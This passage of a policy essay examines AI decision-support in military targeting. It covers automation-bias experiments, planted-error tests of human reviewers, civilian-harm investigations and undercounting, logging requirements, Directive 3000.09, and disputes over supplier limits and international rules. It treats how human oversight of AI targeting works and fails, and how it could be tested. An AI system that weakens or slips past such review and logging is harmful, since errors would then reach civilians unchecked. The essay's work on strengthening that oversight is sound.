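Kahn and colleagues provide the best evidence on future officers. In May 2025 they gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. They focused on the easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture was enough to find the right answer. When the AI's advice was wrong, the predicted chance of switching to the wrong answer was 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the comparison group.

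Training may explain the difference, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets volunteered in exchange for a small course credit and took the test about three years after the public did. They were also much better at the task, getting 77 percent of the practice rounds right. The public got 52 percent, little better than guessing. The comparison adjusts for this gap in accuracy.

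Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, and conclude that people were more likely to distrust good advice than to accept bad advice. I find no support for that conclusion in the counts.

The advice was right or wrong at random, so only about half of the cadets' 516 rounds can have come with correct advice. Yet 229 rounds count as rejections because the cadet did not change their answer. Given how well the cadets did in practice, the cadet had probably been right from the start in most of those rounds and had nothing to change.

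Every participant who had a chance to reconsider had first received a recommendation, so the experiment also could not test the kind of error that mattered at Minab, where staff expected software to flag outdated data and it did not.

Other research suggests that expertise and real stakes reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task, while studies of experts doing realistic work found much weaker effects or none. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

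The aircraft experiments may also understate the problem in targeting. Participants gave their own answer before they heard the advice, whereas an officer reviewing a list sees the program's answer first. Armed forces could copy the experiments by having reviewers classify the raw image or report before they see the software's label.

### People choosing targets alone also make mistakes

Defenders of AI targeting reply that people are a poor standard of comparison. They have a point, since people misplaced the target in Belgrade, mistook the hospital in Kunduz for another building, and followed an aid worker in Kabul for eight hours without realizing their mistake. On the Vincennes, relying on the machine's data would have saved 290 lives. Larry Lewis told O'Connor that civilian casualties, in his experience, "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged".

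A program could challenge those assumptions. But Lewis also warned that AI that only copies existing military tasks can speed up the same errors, and said that armed forces rarely ask suppliers for features that prevent civilian harm. As with Maven in Somalia, outsiders lack the data to compare software fairly with people. Lavender's reported accuracy of 90 percent means little without the error rate of analysts working alone, which the Israeli army has not published.

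### How to tell whether review is real

The simplest measure of human review is the share of proposals that reviewers reject. If the program is wrong 10 percent of the time and reviewers reject one target in a thousand, they catch at most 1 percent of its errors. But a rejection rate near the program's error rate doesn't show that the review works. If the reviewers in the earlier example catch 50 of the 100 wrong proposals and mistakenly reject 45 of the 900 good ones, their rejection rate is 9.5 percent, even though half of the wrong targets still pass and nearly half of the rejections are mistakes.

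Planted errors, like the practice requests that could test generals, are more informative. The testers could model them on known failures, such as a barracks that became a school, a man who shares a fighter's name, or two reports that trace to one source. The system would have to remove every planted target automatically after review, whatever the reviewer decided, so that none could reach a crew. Reviewing 20 a day at 14.4 minutes each would take less than five of the reviewers' 240 hours. The test would also give reviewers a reason to stay alert when the software is usually right.

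One day's results would not be enough to estimate how often reviewers catch errors. If they caught 10 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 73 percent. If they caught 50 of 100, the range would narrow to about 40 to 60 percent.

Two more records would help explain a poor score. The system can log whether a reviewer opened any source that the program had not selected, which is more revealing than how long the file stayed on the screen. A headquarters can also record how often commanders overrule a refusal and what happens to the people who refuse most often, since their colleagues will notice if they keep getting transferred.

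Commanders can also use planted errors to measure how the pace of review affects accuracy. If reviewers catch half of them with 14 minutes per target and 80 percent with 40 minutes, a commander who wants the faster pace can see how many more wrong targets it will let through.

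## Investigating strikes and learning from them

Planted errors test reviewers only on mistakes that somebody has already thought of. An armed force has to investigate its real strikes to find mistakes nobody has anticipated.

### Assessing the damage

Suppose the bombs have hit the rocket warehouse. Several groups of staff then study the result under rules in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Methodology for Combat Assessment* (2019), since replaced by a newer edition.

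Battle damage assessment examines a strike's effects on the target. Intelligence analysts judge how much of the warehouse the bombs destroyed, whether the enemy can still store rockets there, how long repairs would take, and how the loss affects the wider rocket supply. Operations staff check whether the bombs worked as the weaponeers predicted.

Collateral damage assessment covers damage to the target's surroundings, such as nearby houses. Staff compare the damage they see, infer or hear about with the estimate made before the strike. If they find unexpected harm, they look for a cause, such as a misidentified target, a faulty bomb, a secondary explosion or human error.

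They then enter the result in the target's file in MIDB, the database that held the wrong label for the Minab school. The 2019 rules require a yes or no for collateral damage, a free-text description, and the level of the estimate. The rules don't require separate fields for the predicted and actual numbers of casualties. If analysts predicted 3 casualties and 12 people died, the entry might be "yes", a few sentences and "Level 5". Comparing predictions with outcomes for a thousand strikes would therefore require reading the description of each one.

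The military tracks how its weapons perform more systematically. Commands regularly send strike logs and damage reports to a technical group on munitions, which uses them to check its data on weapon effects. Correcting an error in the target list takes more steps. If staff discover that a warehouse on the list was really a shelter, they may not have permission to correct the database. They pass their findings to the Defense Intelligence Agency, and the organisation responsible for that record has to review and change it.

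### When the military accepts a report of civilian harm

A civilian harm assessment starts when someone reports that an American operation may have hurt civilians. The report can come from a pilot, an aid group, a newspaper or a neighbour with a telephone. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 3000.17* (2023), the Pentagon's instruction on civilian harm, sets out up to three stages:

1. In an initial review, staff look for duplicate reports and search the records for an operation that fits the time and place. If they find none, they can recommend closing the case.
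2. In the assessment, they gather the available evidence and judge whether the operation harmed civilians, how many, and how it happened.
3. A commander may order a formal investigation if questions remain, the case is complex, or someone may have broken the rules. The unpublished Minab inquiry is one of these.

Nobody directly involved in the strike may conduct the first two stages. The command must reopen a case, or start an investigation, if new evidence could change the result.

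The standard of proof is "more likely than not". The military should accept a report if there is reason to believe that its operation hurt civilians and no stronger reason to believe that it didn't. Suppose a neighbour names four people who died in the houses across the road, the strike log matches the account, and the drone video is inconclusive. Staff should accept the report even without images to confirm it. Accepting it doesn't mean that anyone broke the law.

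The standard is reasonable, but its effect depends on how hard staff look for evidence. Under the policy, they should interview witnesses only where "reasonably practicable". Daphne Eviatar of Amnesty International objected in InterAction's *Defense Department Releases First-Ever Policy on Civilian Harm Mitigation* that interviews are critical to any fair assessment.

Without interviews, staff may have little except aerial video, which can miss deaths. *The Uncounted* (Khan and Gopal, 2017) recounts how the coalition bombed Basim Razzo's home in Mosul and posted the video online as the destruction of a car-bomb factory. The video showed the building exploding, but not the four people who died inside. Video can also miss the recovery of bodies, since neighbours may take hours to dig them out, long after the aircraft has left.

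Video that shows no bodies is weak evidence that a strike killed no civilians. Suppose that 20 percent of strikes on a certain kind of house kill a civilian, and that the video shows a body in only a tenth of those cases. If a clip shows no bodies, the chance that the strike killed a civilian falls from 20 percent to about 18 percent, which gives an officer little reason to close the case.

### Checking the official count on the ground

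Khan and Gopal carried out the best-known test of the military's figures. According to Common Dreams (2017), they visited nearly 150 bombing sites in northern Iraq between April 2016 and June 2017. Their main sample was 103 air strikes in two towns and a district of Mosul. They interviewed survivors and neighbours, examined the damage and compared the accounts with satellite images.

About one in five strikes in the sample had killed a civilian. Khan told Democracy Now! (2017) that the coalition had acknowledged 466 civilian deaths in Iraq, from 89 of its more than 14,000 strikes. That is about one strike in 157, so the rate in the sample was 31 times the official rate.

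All the sampled strikes were in populated places, while the 14,000 included strikes on open country, so the true ratio for the whole campaign may well have been lower. A comparison within the sample avoids this problem. Khan told Airwars that the 103 strikes killed 75 civilians, and the coalition had admitted none of those deaths.

Another air force might have dropped some of the bombs, so Khan and Gopal made a second count, limited to sites near a strike in the coalition's records. They found 65 strikes within 600 metres of a recorded one, and 15 of these had killed at least 54 civilians in total, according to the passage reprinted in Transform Defence's *The human tragedies of ‘precision’ bombings* (2018). Witnesses can be wrong, and a dead fighter's family may describe him as a civilian, but such errors would have to be very common to explain the gap.

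Khan and Gopal found that some of the dead had been near a real Islamic State target. In many other cases, they attributed the deaths to poor or outdated intelligence. A Central Command spokesman told them that the coalition was conducting "one of the most precise air campaigns in military history".

A gap this large can arise without anyone lying. A death may go unreported, or the report may lack a date or location. Staff may search the wrong part of the log, the video may not show the victims, and a reviewer may want more proof than the standard requires. If each of these five failures removes half of the remaining cases, the official count includes one in 32.

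Some of these losses appear in the military's own files. In December 2021, The New York Times' *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* analysed more than 1,300 confidential assessments of alleged civilian harm, mainly from the war against Islamic State. Khan and colleagues also visited more than 100 sites. The military had counted 1,417 civilian deaths from air strikes in that war, but the Times found hundreds more and concluded that staff had dismissed many reports after very little checking.

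The military and the Times also disagreed about causes. In its files, the military blamed misidentification in only 4 percent of cases. The Times found that misidentification was a major factor in 17 percent of incidents at the sites it visited, and that these incidents accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. The 4 percent figure is especially hard to believe because the Joint Chiefs had written in 2015 that misidentification caused most such incidents. If staff misrecord the cause of an incident, commanders will correct the wrong step. Central Command's spokesman replied that mistakes happen even with the best technology, and that the military tries to learn from them.

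### The 2022 plan

In January 2022, the month after the Times published its analysis, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a reform plan. The Pentagon released it that August as the *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan*. Just Security attributes the plan to press reports of botched strikes and pressure from campaign groups. The plan called for a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to collect lessons and train staff. It also created teams to tell commanders about civilians in the area, and cells to assess harm. A new database would hold the results in a standard form.

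The plan did not meet all of campaigners' demands. InterAction (2022), a network of aid organisations, had joined nine other groups in asking the Pentagon to review old reports that it might have wrongly dismissed. Under the 2023 instruction, staff reopen a case when new evidence or serious doubts emerge, which leaves much of the work of finding errors to outsiders.

The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) found that by February 2025 the Pentagon had made progress, having written policies, hired specialists and restarted a school for red teams. But it had fallen behind on the plan's 133 actions, which were due by September 2025. The steering committee didn't name the offices responsible for them until December 2024, and testers found the database unusable. The Joint Staff disputed some of the criticism of the committee.

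The Pentagon rejected advice from Congress's auditors to set measures of the plan's effect, so there is no good way to calculate how many lives the programme saved.

### What the Pentagon cut

In March 2025 the Pentagon told staff that it would close both the centre and the related policy office, according to Ismay and Khan's *Hegseth cuts Pentagon work on preventing civilian harm*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had asked senior commanders to choose among three levels of cuts. Nine chose the mildest and two refused all three, according to ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). Central Command warned in a memo that cuts would raise the risk of misidentifying targets.

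Both offices lost most of their staff anyway. The sources give different figures for the original staff numbers, perhaps because some include contractors or vacant posts. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) draws on the centre's unreleased annual report.

| | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole programme | just under 200 | about two dozen, some part-time |
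| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | 40 (The Intercept) or about 30 (ProPublica) | 9 |
| Central Command's team | 16 (ProPublica) or 10 (The Intercept) | 1 |

The Army stopped paying for the database and the red-team instructors, but the law behind the programme has not changed. One provision requires the Pentagon to have a policy on civilian casualties and to oversee compliance with it. Another requires it to run the centre, and in May 2025 the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal that provision.

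The Department of Defense Inspector General warned that the Pentagon may not be complying with its own policy, and recommended a plan to meet both requirements. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, saw no need for a plan. He replied that the Pentagon had appointed the required official and that the centre still had full-time staff. As of May 2026, the disagreement was unresolved.

Colby has since proposed a partial revival. ProPublica reported in August that his April 2026 memo recommended 70 full-time posts, about a third of the old staff, and moving the centre from the Army to the Joint Staff. *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reports that in September the United States sent no delegation to an allied meeting on civilian harm, part of an effort it had co-founded.

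The cuts left very little capacity to investigate strikes in the Iran war. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command said he knew of one active civilian casualty investigation after the use of 13,629 munitions, according to The Intercept. He also said the military had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents. If the command's one remaining specialist spent two working days on each of 300 reports, the work would take more than two years.

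The Pentagon acknowledged 153 civilian deaths in 2025, excluding people killed in strikes on boats, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). ProPublica attributes all 153 to the spring campaign in Yemen, where Airwars tracked reports of at least 224. The Pentagon's figure is about two-thirds of that, a much smaller gap than Khan and Gopal found in Iraq. But most of the 153 people died in two strikes that were too large to overlook, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well the military counts deaths in smaller strikes, such as one that kills a single family.

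### What an investigator needs from the software

The Joint Chiefs wrote in 2019 that nobody can assess the accuracy of targeting without understanding "the logic and information that drove its planning and execution". They also warned that some of the data from a strike is perishable. When software proposes the targets, part of the logic is in a program that its supplier may update soon after the strike.

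AI can make a strike easier to investigate. Software can log every recommendation and click, which no human staff could do by hand. Investigators can also rerun the version of the program used at the time on the original data with one change, such as a newer photograph, and see whether it still recommends the strike. They can't run the same test on an analyst, who can't forget what happened. Once investigators find a bad source, they can search for every other target that depended on it.

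AI also leaves investigators with fewer witnesses. If 20 people do the work of 2,000, far fewer can recall handling a particular file, and an officer who approved 50 targets in a day may remember none of them. Investigators then have to rely on the log instead of memory.

A log of approvals is a poor replacement. Suppose two officers each approve a target after 70 seconds. One compared the raw image with the label, and the other assumed that a colleague had done so. The log has the same entry for both. To distinguish them, an investigator would need a fuller record:

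| What the system should save | What an investigator could learn |
|---|---|
| The target data as it stood at approval, with the date of each source | Whether the officer saw an outdated label or overlooked a correct one |
| The model's version, settings and exact output | Whether the program made the error, and where else it may have done so |
| The alternatives and warnings on the screen, and those the program hid | Whether the officer had a reason to choose differently |
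| The time spent and the sources opened | Whether the officer could have checked the claim |
| A sentence from the officer, written before the strike | Which evidence the officer thought decisive |

Investigators need the versions of the data and software that were in use at the time of the strike, because people keep changing both afterward. If an analyst corrects the database the next morning, an investigator who opens it a week later will think the officer ignored a clear warning. After Minab, Palantir added a function that flags inconsistent intelligence, so a replay on the current software could produce an alert that nobody saw at the time. A language model may also answer the same question differently on a second try, so the system has to save the original answer.

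The written reason is the least reliable of these records. Busy officers will paste a standard phrase, or have a chatbot write one. Still, a reason written before the strike isn't influenced by hindsight, and an investigator can ask the officer about it. Officers will be more honest if their notes don't automatically become evidence against them. The Department of Defense already tells commands to leave out findings about individuals when they circulate lessons from an investigation.

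The 2023 instruction requires commands to keep a minimum set of data about each case, including the date, place, type of operation, units, casualties, lessons and details such as the munition. The required data doesn't include the software, the data version or the model version. A command could therefore follow the rule and still be unable to find out how many of its fatal mistakes began with a program's recommendation.

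Brian Hudson argues in *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that credible evidence of grave harm should suspend use of the AI system in similar missions until an independent review is complete. This would give commanders a strong reason to finish investigations quickly, but also a reason to reject reports, since accepting one would mean losing the system. Somebody outside the command would therefore have to decide whether the evidence is credible.

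### Learning from an incomplete record

A forecaster is well calibrated if things they call 90 percent likely happen about 90 percent of the time. An analyst or a program can't become well calibrated without finding out when they were wrong.

Suppose a program predicts no civilian deaths for 1,000 strikes, and 200 of them kill civilians, the same rate as in Khan and Gopal's sample. If the military records civilian deaths at the coalition's official rate of one in every 157 strikes, it will count only about six of the 200. The program was right 80 percent of the time, but the records would show 99.4 percent, and the analysts who rely on it would have no reason to doubt that figure.

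Retraining the program on this record would make it worse, since the record shows no harm for 194 fatal strikes, as the Dutch form did for Hawija. The six recorded cases wouldn't be typical either, because staff can most easily confirm deaths that happen outdoors in front of a camera, or where survivors can reach a journalist. The program might learn to predict harm to people in the street but not to families indoors.

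More computing power doesn't help with this, and neither does a faster assessment. According to The Intercept, the centre's report describes a prototype AI assistant that cut the time needed to assess the civilian environment by 97 percent in an Army exercise. That figure measures speed, and finding out whether the assessments were accurate requires checking them against what was really there.

A modest random sample would reveal more. If investigators chose 50 strikes at random and studied each as thoroughly as Khan and Gopal did, they might find that 10 had killed civilians. The true rate could then plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 33 percent, a wide range but easily enough to disprove an official rate below 1 percent. They would also learn which kinds of death the usual process misses.

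The sample would be hardest to study during a war, when investigators can't reach many of the sites. They could telephone witnesses, compare satellite images and ask hospitals for records, but some cases would remain unsolved. Staff should enter those as "unknown" rather than "zero", because an analyst or a program will later treat a zero as a successful prediction.

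## Rules that bind AI to the approval chain

Investigators can find out which version of a model was used, or why an officer approved a strike, only if someone was required to record it. American rules are much stricter for weapons than for the software that proposes their targets. Before the Pentagon fields a missile that chooses its own target, senior officials normally have to check that people can control it. No equivalent rule covers software that chooses a target and leaves a person to approve the strike.

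### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The Department of Defense's updated version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones. A weapon that selects its own targets counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and could stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

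Suppose the rockets leave the warehouse on three trucks. If an operator selects those three trucks and the weapon's software sets the order of attack, the weapon is semi-autonomous. If the operator sets it to search for any truck of that model, it is autonomous, because a type of vehicle doesn't count as a specific group.

Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator and time the shot, provided that the operator controls which targets are selected. A weapon can therefore be semi-autonomous whether its operator studies every suggestion or accepts them all within seconds.

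The design of a weapon in either class must let its commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment," a phrase the directive's glossary doesn't define. The directive doesn't require a person to approve every shot, though people often assume the phrase means that. A commander can exercise the judgment earlier, when deciding where and when to switch the weapon on.

Other requirements make the phrase more specific. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits the commander intended, or else stop or request an operator's input. Trained operators must be able to understand its display and turn its functions on and off. If a commander sends an autonomous drone to hunt rocket launchers in a valley for two hours, it has to stop or request input when the two hours are up. But before then, it may attack something that drove into the valley long after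 the commander last looked.

The Department of Defense wants the risk of unintended attacks reduced to "acceptable levels", but the directive doesn't specify a number. That standard is as open to interpretation as the "reasonable certainty" required for identifying a target.

### Who reviews a new weapon

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before forces use it. The under secretary for research must also give approval at the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition at the second.

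In the first review, reviewers check that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for the risk to people and objects that aren't targets. In the second, they check that tests have demonstrated human control, and that someone will watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use that could make it fail. If the algorithms, mission or types of target later change substantially, the weapon needs a new review.

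Four kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, by firing at equipment during sudden or massed attacks;
- supervised autonomous weapons that fire at equipment to defend uncrewed vehicles and ships;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

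A Patriot battery in automatic mode probably fits the second exemption. Limiting a weapon to "equipment" targets is a weak safeguard, because a system that mistakes a crewed aircraft for a missile will kill the crew, as Patriots did with three airmen in 2003.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for "urgent military need" if one of the reviewing officials asks. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver and doesn't require a later review. An official who reads "urgent" as broadly as Talon Anvil read "self-defence" could avoid the review quite often.

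Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). He later published the experiments on automation bias with Lauren Kahn.

### The rewrite and the military objection

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. One aim, according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) pointed out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant. The deadline fell on 3 September, so the 2023 text may no longer be in force.

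The military case against binding rules is that they would slow lawful defence. A missile flying at 900 metres a second covers 18 kilometres in 20 seconds. If ten arrive together, an operator who must approve every interception has two seconds for each. Senior reviews also take time, and an enemy may change its drones faster than officials can approve a weapon to counter them. If a country accepts such rules and its enemies do not, it alone bears these risks.

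The argument about incoming missiles is correct, but the directive already exempts supervised defensive weapons and doesn't require approval of each shot. The concern about slow reviews is more serious, but faster approval has its own dangers. Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how he would protect American and allied forces if the new version shortened testing. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the senator's concern as unintended harm to Americans and allies. If an undertested weapon can't reliably tell friend from enemy, its mistakes will endanger friendly forces nearby.

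The objection is much weaker for planned strikes. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that an attacker should not "manufacture the very time pressure that it then invokes" to excuse missing precautions. This is a good reply when the attacker controls the timetable, as the United States did on the first day of its campaign against Iran, but it is less convincing when a launcher is about to fire.

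### Software that only recommends a target

The directive applies only to weapon systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), conclude that this leaves out software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. The boundary isn't perfectly clear, because the Pentagon's dictionary counts the related equipment a weapon needs as part of the weapon system. But a program like Maven, which serves a whole command, is hard to describe as part of any one weapon.

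The directive can therefore cover a function in one system but not the same function in another. It applies if software aboard an armed drone points out a truck to the operator, but probably not if Maven points out the same truck on a screen at headquarters.

In the strike on the school at Minab, the Tomahawk missiles were presumably semi-autonomous weapons under the directive, and they flew to the target that staff had selected. The mistake was in the target database. Some staff expected the Maven software to catch it, but Maven wasn't a weapon, so it didn't need the senior review that an autonomous weapon does. If it had, officials would have had to confirm that someone was watching for harmful changes in its data. That might not have corrected the school's entry, but someone would have been responsible for checking the data.

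In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, Villar argues that decision-support software can weaken human judgment as much as an autonomous weapon does. With an autonomous weapon, people make a general judgment in advance and the weapon applies it to events they couldn't foresee. Decision-support software selects the data it treats as relevant and generates a target from them, so the operator approves the result without the context needed to judge whether the attack is lawful. Villar does not extend this objection to software that only displays information and leaves people to identify possible targets.

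The argument applies to an officer who sees only a name and a score. It is too strong if it means that an operator can never recover the missing context, because an analyst who opens the original video and finds a family in the courtyard has recovered the most important part.

Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, propose a definition that would close the gap. They would require extra oversight for any military system that meets two tests:

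1. It depends on modern AI methods that bring particular risks, such as misidentifying targets in unfamiliar places or getting worse after deployment.
2. The AI contributes to decisions or advice about lethal force with some degree of autonomy, whether or not a person supervises it.

The list of such systems includes Maven and Lavender. A missile battery that follows simple fixed rules would fail the first test, even if it fires by itself, and would remain under the older rules. The drawback is that the tests are broad. A program that translates an intercepted message before a strike could arguably meet both, and regulators who had to review every such tool would have less time for tools that rank targets.

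### Buying a targeting program

The Pentagon could also require human control when it buys software. Most of its custom software goes through the Software Acquisition Pathway, which lets developers deliver a basic version quickly and keep improving it. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) tested the pathway on two imaginary programs. One combined images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets, and the other planned fuel-efficient flights.

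They followed both programs through the planning phase and looked for guidance on five concerns. For the targeting program, they rated the guidance on testing "explicit", but the guidance on data, cybersecurity and traceability, later updates, and human oversight only "partial". The buyers must write strategies for testing, cybersecurity and product support, but the pathway doesn't require an oversight plan or a review of whether people can override the system.

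The gap matters less for the flight planner, whose operator can check a route against known figures for fuel, weight and weather. An officer can't check a recommended target that way, and also has to recognise when the program is working outside the conditions its developers tested.

| | Autonomous weapon that needs senior review | Software that recommends targets |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Three senior officials, twice | Ordinary approval for a software program |
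| Human control | Officials check it at both reviews | No required plan or dedicated review |
| Testing | Realistic tests against an enemy who adapts | A required test strategy, with the AI-specific advice in separate guidance |
| Major change to the model | New senior review | No clear trigger for renewed approval |

The Pentagon's published ethical principles and strategy for responsible AI do address human oversight, and a careful program manager could base an oversight plan on them. But a manager can complete the required paperwork without writing one. Lugo and Davis also warn that, without an added rule, buyers may not be able to trace a fielded version to the exact data and model weights behind it. An investigator would need that information to find out whether a bad recommendation came from poor data or a tampered model.

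The evidence is limited because both programs were fictional and one analyst did all the rating. Pentagon offices may do better in practice than the written rules require. Lugo and Davis recommend a separate track for AI within the pathway, with mandatory content on oversight. That seems a modest change, since buyers already write much longer documents on less important matters.

### What Congress has drafted

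The defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2027 might close some of these gaps. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The draft would write the directive's review process into law and specify what human judgment requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control.

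The draft would also require systems to record the data and logic behind target selection, and would create a central register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. These provisions would help investigators more than another statement about human responsibility, because they would produce evidence. The rules cover military AI as well as autonomous weapons, so they might apply to programs like Maven, depending on how officials interpret the final definitions.

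The Pentagon's office for operational testing would have to check that the systems work in realistic conditions. The Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

The House committee's version would have the Pentagon update its own directive and consider many of the same issues, but with more discretion. The House had passed its bill by mid-October, while the Senate's version had passed only in committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The difference between the two versions matters for oversight because a directive can change in 90 days, while changing a law takes another vote in Congress.

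The Senate draft contains one absolute ban, on using AI for a "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Existing American commitments are softer. In its 2022 nuclear policy, the Biden administration promised to keep a person in the loop for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The defence act for 2025 includes a policy statement that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out such a decision. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

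The proposed ban is firmer than the 2022 promise but narrower, because it covers the launch decision and not the information behind it. If a warning program mistook a group of satellites for incoming missiles, the president could decide to launch without any help from AI and still start a nuclear war because of the program's error. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a separate bill to ban AI from nuclear targeting, but the committee left that ban out.

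### Limits set by the supplier

A company can also try to limit military use of its AI by contract. In January 2026, as part of a new AI strategy, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, whose model Claude is reportedly part of Maven, rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using the model for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions", including designating the company a supply-chain risk.

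The argument for the Pentagon's position is that elected leaders and commanders, unlike a company, answer for the use of force. A company's limit might block a lawful operation during a war, and a force with ten AI suppliers could face ten different sets of restrictions. The government also argued in court that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough for weapons that choose targets without a person. A developer may well know more about such weaknesses than the buyer. The state's own limits can also change quickly, which weakens the argument for leaving everything to the chain of command. The president ordered the rewrite of the main directive only five months after Hegseth's order. "Any lawful use" leaves stricter rules of engagement in place, but commanders can loosen those too.

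Courts have so far ruled once for each side. In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case, The Next Web reported. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. These cases concern how the government may treat a supplier and don't settle who should limit the use of AI in lethal decisions.

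The disputed ban on fully autonomous weapons would make little difference to target lists, because it still allows a model to help rank a thousand targets a day if a person approves each one. Villar similarly criticises Anthropic's position for seeming to treat human authorisation as the central safeguard. A supplier has some of the independence that made the Danish officers in Qatar useful, because it doesn't answer to the commander who wants the strike. But it normally can't see individual targets, and the Pentagon can replace it with a more compliant company.

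Contracts could do more good by assigning specific checks. After Minab, Palantir said it was not responsible for identifying deficiencies in the underlying intelligence. If the contract had said who was responsible, the command would have known before the war whether anyone was doing that check.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments discuss autonomous weapons and decision support in partly separate international forums. Talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. According to Villar, states there have not agreed on how much human involvement the law requires. Some ask for "sufficient" or "appropriate" involvement, while others want stricter "meaningful" control. The central phrase of the American directive uses one side's wording in this dispute.

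Informal exchanges held in Geneva in June 2026 under General Assembly resolution 80/58 covered military AI more broadly and were open to outside organisations as well as governments. In its briefing for the meeting, Human Rights Watch complained that earlier declarations on military AI rely on abstract language about "responsibility", which can obscure states' existing legal duties.

Blanchard and Bruun set out three ways governments could handle decision-support systems: add them to the talks on autonomous weapons, create a separate process, or take no specific approach. The first would use existing expertise but could give deadlocked negotiators another subject to disagree about. A separate process could concentrate on how people use recommendations, but governments would have to find the time and will for it. Taking no specific approach would leave decision-support systems to existing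 law and each country's own rules. Blanchard and Bruun think that the evidence could justify any of the three and that the choice depends on political will.

### What each proposal would strengthen

Human Rights Watch wants an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions" until states have put safeguards in place, including limits that keep the speed and scale of operations within what users can mentally handle. The moratorium would most affect identification and validation, but it is hard to say what counts as the basis for a decision. The moratorium would clearly forbid a target supported only by Lavender's score, but it might allow one that Maven flagged and an informant then confirmed. It should allow a program that looks for civilians before a strike, since the program's purpose is to give people a reason not to attack.

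Rosen and Anderson-Samways would keep decision-support systems in use but extend the directive to them. They also want more research, acquisition standards and training. The Red Cross's best-known proposal, from 2021, would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or aimed at people, and limit the targets, area and duration of the rest.

| Proposal | Step it would mainly strengthen | Main difficulty |
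|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch: moratorium on AI as the basis for targeting | Identification and validation | Deciding what counts as the "basis" |
| Rosen and Anderson-Samways: one accountable person for each engagement | Approval | The people who set thresholds may escape blame |
| Rosen and Anderson-Samways: careful review of every AI-generated target at every stage | Every step before the strike | Reviewers' time |
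| Rosen and Anderson-Samways: saved logs and reasoning | Investigation | A model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer |
| Red Cross: bans and limits on autonomous weapons | Execution | It doesn't reach software that only recommends |
| Blanchard and Bruun: consider separate talks and fund research | No single step | Years may pass before any rule exists |

Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want lawyers to review decision-support systems as a "means or method of warfare", the category that triggers a legal review of new weapons. Lawyers could then learn a program's threshold and error rate before anyone relied on it.

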